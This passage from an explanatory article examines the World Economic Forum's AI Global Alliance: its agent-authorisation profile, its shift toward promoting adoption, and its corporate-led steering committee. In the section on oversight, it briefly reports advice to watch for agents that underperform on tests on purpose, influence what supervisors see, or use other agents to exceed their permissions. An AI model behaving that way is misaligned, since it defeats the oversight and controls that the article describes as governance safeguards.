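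Every agent should have its own identifier and access only to the data and tools its task requires (least privilege), and a log should record all its actions. Staff need a manual procedure for critical work in case the agent fails. The level of human oversight depends on the risk. In a risky setting, a person approves each important decision, while in a stable one a person may watch and step in when necessary.

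The report does not set a level of acceptable risk, so each organisation has to set its own, as with the Presidio framework. The World Economic Forum called defining such thresholds a central challenge in managing AI risk.

In an article on the report, the World Economic Forum (2025) advised organisations to introduce an agent as carefully as they would a new employee. The final report in the series, published in May 2026, keeps this comparison but adds that an agent has no clear legal status, moral responsibility or reputation to protect, so rules and supervision have to make up for what is missing.

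### How an agent gets permission to act

According to the World Economic Forum's 2026 report, companies can increasingly describe what an agent can do but often cannot say what it is allowed to do. The report proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written authorisation that covers one agent in one workflow, so an agent used in several workflows needs a separate profile for each.

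An ACAP has seven sections. They might read as follows for an agent that pays suppliers' invoices (the example and its figures are invented):

- **A. Identity and scope.** The agent checks invoices against orders and pays them. It does not negotiate with suppliers.
- **B. Operating context.** It works in the accounts system of one company, in one country.
- **C. Authority and consequential events.** It may pay up to €500 alone and larger sums with a manager's approval. It may never change a supplier's bank details.
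- **D. Controls and enforcement.** The payment system blocks any larger payment without approval, even if a forged invoice has misled the agent.
- **E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates.** The agent must handle 2,000 old invoices with an error rate below 0.5% before release. Its limit can rise to €2,000 after six months without a wrong payment.
- **F. Monitoring, incidents and change log.** Staff record payments, errors and every change to the system.
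- **G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation.** The head of accounts and a risk manager approve the release and review it every six months.

The company fills in the profile in three phases. It first designs the agent's task, limits and controls. It then builds the controls, tests the agent in a sandbox and approves it for use. After release, it monitors the agent and renews, changes or withdraws the authorisation. Each phase ends with a gate that the agent cannot pass until the required evidence and approvals are in place. To give an agent more authority, the company must supply new evidence and obtain new approvals.

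The World Economic Forum's proposal includes a further rule to stop an agent from using another agent to do what it may not do itself. When one agent calls on another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. If the invoice agent may read accounts and make payments, and an email agent may read accounts and send messages, then the email agent may read accounts but not send messages when the invoice agent calls on it. The working group conceded that a group of agents can still break a policy even when each one behaves as approved.

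Human approval also has limits, because reviewers get tired, agents may act faster than people can check, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestion. The group suggested rotating reviewers, testing them with cases whose correct answers are known, and saving their attention for actions with serious consequences. It also wanted companies to watch for agents that deliberately perform badly during tests or try to influence what their supervisors see, and said that no critical limit should depend solely on one AI system checking another.

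The ACAP's main strength is that software enforces its limits. The report lists benefits such as faster deployment at lower risk, but these are the working group's goals, not results from companies that have used the ACAP. The process is also voluntary, and the main approvals come from within the organisation that wants to use the agent. It has no equivalent of the outside auditor or licensing body that the Presidio Recommendations suggested for AI products.

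### Advice for companies and countries

The Alliance first gave advice on business adoption in *Unlocking Value from Generative AI*, the remaining paper of January 2024, which had IBM Consulting as knowledge partner. The paper recommends that companies judge each use case separately, by what it would contribute to the business, whether their staff, data and systems are ready, and whether the investment makes sense. It advises companies to hold off on any project that fails one of these tests.

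The September 2025 playbook on responsible AI, produced with Accenture, has nine "plays", or sets of steps for putting principles into practice. The World Economic Forum says these should help governments and businesses expand their use of AI safely and inclusively. The playbook presents responsibility largely as a condition for growth, and its summary calls responsible AI an "opportunity for innovation and trust".

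Most of the other reports from 2025 and 2026 are about business or national strategy:

- **January 2025.** *Industries in the Intelligent Age* is a series on AI in different sectors. *Blueprint for Intelligent Economies*, with KPMG, advises countries on investment, infrastructure and regional cooperation.
- **December 2025.** *From Paradox to Progress*, with Accenture, covers AI's energy use and its possible benefits for energy systems.
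- **January 2026.** *Proof over Promise*, with Accenture, draws lessons from companies that already use AI on a large scale. *Rethinking AI Sovereignty*, with Bain & Company, describes five types of national investment strategy.
- **March 2026.** *Organizational Transformation in the Age of AI*, with Accenture, is about moving from isolated pilots to AI in a company's core work.
- **May 2026.** *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty*, with Bain & Company, helps governments choose between owning infrastructure and relying on foreign partners.
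- **June 2026.** *Asia's Human-led AI Opportunity*, with Accenture, argues that people must keep setting direction, exercising judgement and taking responsibility. *The AI-First Operating System*, with Kearney, draws on more than 50 organisations that have rebuilt their business around AI.

### A new name and a new home

The Alliance changed both its host and its name during these years. In October 2024, Cathy Li signed the report on regulation as deputy head of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. By November 2025 she headed the Forum's new Centre for AI Excellence, which now runs the Alliance. The name changed from AI Governance Alliance to AI Global Alliance between that month's report on agents and the report of May 2026.

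The Forum does not seem to have given a reason for the name change. The timeline in the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* omits the change and uses the new name even for the launch in June 2023. The most likely explanation is that "governance" no longer described most of the Alliance's work. At the launch, its main goal was to give advice on responsible generative AI. The page now describes its purpose as driving the global adoption of AI that is transparent, accountable and in line with society's needs.

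### From three tracks to seven

The Alliance began with one track each for safety, business use and regulation. The World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* lists seven workstreams, including "Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities" and "Resilient AI Governance and Regulation", which continue the safety and regulation tracks.

Three workstreams now deal with business use of AI. "AI Transformation of Industries" covers whole sectors, and "AI-First Enterprises" covers companies organised around AI. The third, MINDS ("Meaningful, Intelligent, Novel, and Deployable Solutions"), is a recognition programme for successful uses of AI. Its first group had 18 winners, according to the World Economic Forum's *Centre for AI Excellence*. *Proof over Promise* presents lessons from the programme. MINDS rewards results that companies can already demonstrate, so it provides little information about projects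 that failed.

The other two workstreams cover energy and "AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration". The second continues some of the earlier work on the Global South, including wider access to AI and better data and infrastructure. These subjects now come under the heading of competitiveness, whereas in January 2024 the regulation track discussed them mainly as a matter of unequal power.

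The publications changed even more than the workstreams. The World Economic Forum lists seven from 2023 and 2024, counting each series as one. All seven deal mainly with safety, responsible use or regulation, if the primer on agents counts as safety work. Of the five from 2025, only the responsible-AI playbook and the November report on agents do. Of the seven from the first half of 2026, only the final report on agents does, though it is a guide for companies that want to use them.

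This count is rough, because reports on adoption also discuss safeguards and titles do not show how much work went into each report. But the Alliance's focus has clearly shifted, and regulation has declined the most as a topic. The Alliance's last report mainly about regulation came out in October 2024.

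## Who runs the Alliance, and the charge that it is led by corporations

Forum staff run the Alliance day to day. Cathy Li oversees it as head of the Centre for AI Excellence and also serves on the Forum's executive committee, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cathy Li*. A board of trustees sits above the staff, and the World Economic Forum's *Leadership and governance* names Laurence Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, as a co-chair. Companies supply most of the Forum's revenue, but they influence the Alliance more directly through its membership, its steering committee and the people who write its reports.

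### Membership

The Alliance had over 200 members in November 2023, and the Forum's later figures differ. The Forum's page on the Alliance's history lists 603 members from more than 500 organisations, while the Alliance's main page lists over 1,200 individual members and over 600 organisations. An outside profile, the Digital Watch Observatory's *World Economic Forum*, lists over 600 members from more than 460 organisations.

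None of these figures is dated. The outside profile still uses the Alliance's old name, so its figure is probably the oldest. The history page's timeline runs to June 2026, but the Forum may have added events without updating the count. Most likely the Alliance has about doubled its individual membership and the Forum has updated only one page. If so, much of the growth came from existing member organisations sending more people.

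The Forum doesn't divide the members by sector or explain what a member has to do on either page. A member might attend a single meeting or draft half a report, so the totals are of little use in judging who has influence.

### The steering committee

The World Economic Forum's *Our Partners* lists 15 people on the steering committee. Ten come from companies: two from Google and one each from Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, IBM, Qualcomm, Salesforce, DeepLearning.AI and the consultancy Bain & Company. Three are ministers, from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The other two are academics, Sadie Creese of Oxford and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Nobody represents a civil society group or a trade union, although the committee of the Forum's 2021 Global AI Action Alliance included the head of an international union body.

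Three of the ten company members, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, have "global affairs" in their job titles. Global affairs departments deal with governments, so these members' jobs include discussing regulation with ministers for their companies.

The companies' share of steering committee seats has grown slightly. Emirates 24/7's *World Economic Forum selects Omar Al Olama for Steering Committee* lists the original ten members: six from companies, two ministers and two academics. Since then the committee has added four company members and one minister.

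The published list is only partly up to date. It includes Joel Kaplan, who took over from Nick Clegg at Meta in January 2025, so the Forum has revised it since then. But it still lists Josephine Teo as Singapore's minister for communications and information, a title that changed when the government renamed her ministry in July 2024. Other members may have changed jobs.

The committee's powers are vague. The World Economic Forum says that members "advise on and review the outputs of the Alliance". In its latest annual report, the Forum describes a larger role, saying that the committee "guides" the work on competitiveness, governance and real-world impact. Neither description mentions votes or vetoes, or explains how the Forum chooses members. The Forum does say that the committee consists of "organizations pioneering AI inventions". That criterion favours companies, since it hardly fits a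 minister and would exclude a trade union.

### Who writes the reports

Staff of the Forum and of a knowledge partner usually draft a report, and a working group comments on it. The Technical University of Munich, where one member of the Alliance teaches, describes the Alliance as "led together with IBM and Accenture" in *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*.

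In the Presidio paper, the World Economic Forum credits three of its own employees and seven "project fellows" from IBM. It also thanks 61 working group members for comments on the drafts. Of these, 39 worked for companies, 13 for universities or research institutes and nine for non-profit organisations.

| | Steering committee, 2023 | Steering committee, current list | Presidio working group, 2024 |
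|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 10 | 39 |
| Governments | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Universities and research institutes | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Non-profit organisations | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Trade unions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 61 |

The non-profits included the Future of Life Institute, which had called ten months earlier for a pause in training the most powerful models; EleutherAI, which builds open models; and Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work. People with such different views were unlikely to agree on whether developers should publish model weights, which may be why the paper took no side.

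However, commenting on a draft gives less control than writing it. The paper does not record which comments the drafters accepted, and according to a disclaimer, its opinions are not necessarily those of the people listed.

IBM had a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI models, consulting and watsonx.governance, a product that documents AI models and monitors them for drift. Both functions are among the framework's six guardrails. The paper also refers readers to a publication by IBM's ethics board for an account of AI risks.

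This is weak evidence of bias. Both practices were common before the paper appeared, and the paper mentions no IBM product. Ten of its eleven endnotes cite work from outside IBM, including research from Google, Stanford and MIT. IBM gains if more companies decide they need such tools, but so do its competitors.

Accenture sells consulting and technology services, including help with adopting AI and complying with AI rules, so it can earn fees from new regulation as well as from new AI projects. It would benefit least from advice to use less AI. The same is true of IBM's consulting arm, though the adoption paper it helped to write tells companies to hold off on projects that fail certain tests.

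There is a clearer conflict of interest when companies both write and review reports. IBM and Bain have each been knowledge partners, and a senior figure from each sits on the committee that reviews the Alliance's output. The committee's review of those two companies' own reports is therefore not fully independent.

Smaller companies can also benefit from the association. In July 2026 the software company Altimetrik joined the Centre for AI Excellence. Salivio (2026) reports in *Altimetrik joins World Economic Forum AI excellence centre* that the company's involvement centres on its own product, a system for building AI in large businesses.

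### Does the Alliance weaken governments?

The main published criticisms are about the Forum, multistakeholder bodies or the AI industry in general, not the Alliance itself. How well each point applies to the Alliance has to be judged separately.

Harris Gleckman, who once headed the New York office of the UN's trade and development agency, argues in *Multistakeholderism* (2023) that multistakeholder bodies weaken both the UN and developing countries. He mainly criticizes large international companies and the Forum, which he believes did much to promote the idea.

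Gleckman starts from the principle that countries have equal votes at the UN, however poor they are, and that states are legally responsible for what they do. In a multistakeholder body, the founders choose the members, and a minister becomes one "stakeholder" among executives, academics and charities. A company can leave when the arrangement no longer suits it, while governments remain answerable to the public. These bodies also lack common rules on conflicts of interest and disclosing payments. Gleckman names AI as one of several industries in which leading companies are trying to govern themselves with little state involvement.

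He supports this with the Forum's history. In 2010 the Forum published a 600-page plan, the Global Redesign Initiative, which described intergovernmental institutions as "not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial" part of the international system. In 2019 it signed a cooperation agreement with the office of the UN Secretary-General. That office never asked the General Assembly to approve the agreement.

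Parts of this criticism fit the Alliance well. Three ministers cannot speak for the world's governments, and only one of them, Rwanda's, is from a low-income country. The Alliance's pages on its work and its partners contain no rules on conflicts of interest.

Other parts of the charge fit less well. Governments can ignore the Alliance's output, so no state loses a vote or a legal power. Ministers also have their own reasons to take part. Paula Ingabire of Rwanda told the World Economic Forum that she wanted to ensure her region would not have to "play catch up" in shaping AI governance. A seat on the committee gives her regular access to companies whose products Rwanda is likely to use. Gleckman would probably answer that she should not need an invitation from the Forum to be heard.

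Moving the discussion to governments would not by itself bring in the groups missing from the Alliance's steering committee. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that at the AI summits governments have held since 2023, civil society groups increasingly speak on panels but have little part in setting the agenda or making decisions. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, these groups could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke. Similarly, the Alliance has non-profits among its reviewers but none on its steering committee.

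### How companies gain authority

Calmettes and Pfister (2025), in *Constructing business authority in global governance*, ask why governments accept companies as leaders in public matters even though companies exist to make a profit. They write about the Forum and do not mention the Alliance.

Their answer draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Money, technology and contacts give a company power, but it has authority only when others regard that power as legitimate competence. In their account, the Forum helps companies gain this recognition in three ways. At Davos, executives meet heads of government and Nobel laureates as equals. The UN gave the Forum official standing when Kofi Annan used its 1999 meeting to propose the Global Compact, a partnership between the UN and business. The Forum also publishes reports and rankings that governments use.

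The paper's main example of an influential idea is Schwab's "Fourth Industrial Revolution". The idea presents disruptive technology as inevitable, so governments appear to need guidance from the companies that own it. Some economists doubt that any such revolution is under way and see recent digital technology as a continuation of the previous revolution.

The case for the Alliance has a similar form. In an article for the November 2023 summit, Li told the World Economic Forum that AI was advancing fast, that regulators were struggling to keep up, and that the solution was public-private collaboration. If Calmettes and Pfister are right, such statements raise the standing of AI companies whatever the Alliance's reports recommend.

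But Li's argument may also be correct. Companies hold much of the knowledge needed to regulate AI, and regulators who never spoke to them would know little about what they were regulating. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, industry developed nearly 90% of the most notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier.

This justifies inviting companies, but it does not explain why they need two-thirds of the steering committee or why the committee has no union or consumer group. Workers and customers know things about the effects of AI that its developers may not. The NYU brief itself warns that current ways of involving companies do not provide the transparency that effective oversight requires.

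Calmettes and Pfister make a more convincing case for the Forum's prestige than for its effects. They show that officials adopt its terms and cite its rankings, but not that this changed policy.

### Regulatory capture

An industry has captured a regulator when it can steer the rules to its own benefit at the public's expense. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways in which AI companies and sympathetic governments may bring this about, from lobbying to retaliating against whistleblowers. They looked for these in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common were trying to shape public debate and evading existing laws or reading them contentiously. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

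The study mentions neither the Forum nor the Alliance, but two items on its list resemble criticisms of them:

- **Standard setting in consortia.** Companies use a favourable group to set standards or practices without other affected parties. The Alliance had academics and non-profits review the Presidio paper, so the description fits only in part. But no government or union took part in that review, and the Alliance does not set binding standards.
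- **Ethics washing.** Companies present themselves as guardians of ethics or safety without doing anything meaningful about it. Whether this applies depends on what members do after a report appears, and the Presidio framework has no reporting scheme that would reveal it.

There is reason for some caution about these numbers. Researchers had collected 25 of the 100 articles for being about capture, and the other 75 all came from Reuters. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same items for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues also do not claim that these tactics changed any particular law.

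In the Alliance's defence, its 2024 reports on regulation warn of some of the same dangers, including concentrated power and companies capturing an AI agency. A body that existed only to promote its members would have little reason to include these warnings. But the working groups did not apply them to the Alliance itself, for example by publishing rules on conflicts of interest.

### Does "existing law first" favour companies?

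The October 2024 report's advice to start with existing law could suit AI developers. Under that approach, they face fewer new duties and can often continue practices such as training on copyrighted work while judges decide what an old law means.

Companies do not all want the same kind of regulation, however. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a new agency to license powerful models, while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to rely on existing regulators. The report's advice is closer to IBM's position, and both companies have a seat on the steering committee. Accenture, which helped write the report, could sell compliance advice under either system.

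If companies often evade or misread existing law, as Birhane and colleagues found in the news coverage, strict enforcement would hurt them. The report's support for stronger regulators and publicly funded civil society groups does not obviously favour industry either.

The stronger sign of corporate influence is that neither the Presidio framework nor the 2026 authorisation profile for AI agents took up the licensing idea of June 2023. One would expect this omission from a group in which companies hold most of the seats, but also from any voluntary body that wants companies to follow its advice, so it does not prove that companies insisted on it.

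### Evidence of influence

There is little public evidence that the Alliance has changed what governments or companies do. The World Economic Forum's main page for the Alliance has a section headed "How we are driving impact", which mentions bringing people together, publishing reports and "leading forward-thinking regulatory practices", but names no law, technical standard or company policy that came out of this work. The Forum's timeline consists of meetings and publications.

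Neither page names anyone who has adopted the Presidio framework. The October 2024 report recommended it, but the report and the framework have the same publisher. Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister on the steering committee, told the World Economic Forum that working with the Alliance was "instrumental" in spreading the benefits of AI. He mentioned plans for a digital economy "roadmap" but no policy that the Alliance had shaped.

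The two pages also do not claim any part in the EU's guidance on its AI Act, in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of advanced models, or in the White House accord of September 2026. This does not rule out influence, since officials may use a report without citing it or hear its ideas from a member.

Similar content would not prove that the Presidio framework influenced a law either. A law that requires red teaming or documentation might seem to follow the framework, but the working group took these methods from earlier research that lawmakers could also read. Better evidence would be a citation in an official document, or a statement by someone who helped draft the law. Such evidence exists for the Forum's older work. Calmettes and Pfister cite a British government paper and a European Commission index that used its research on competitiveness.
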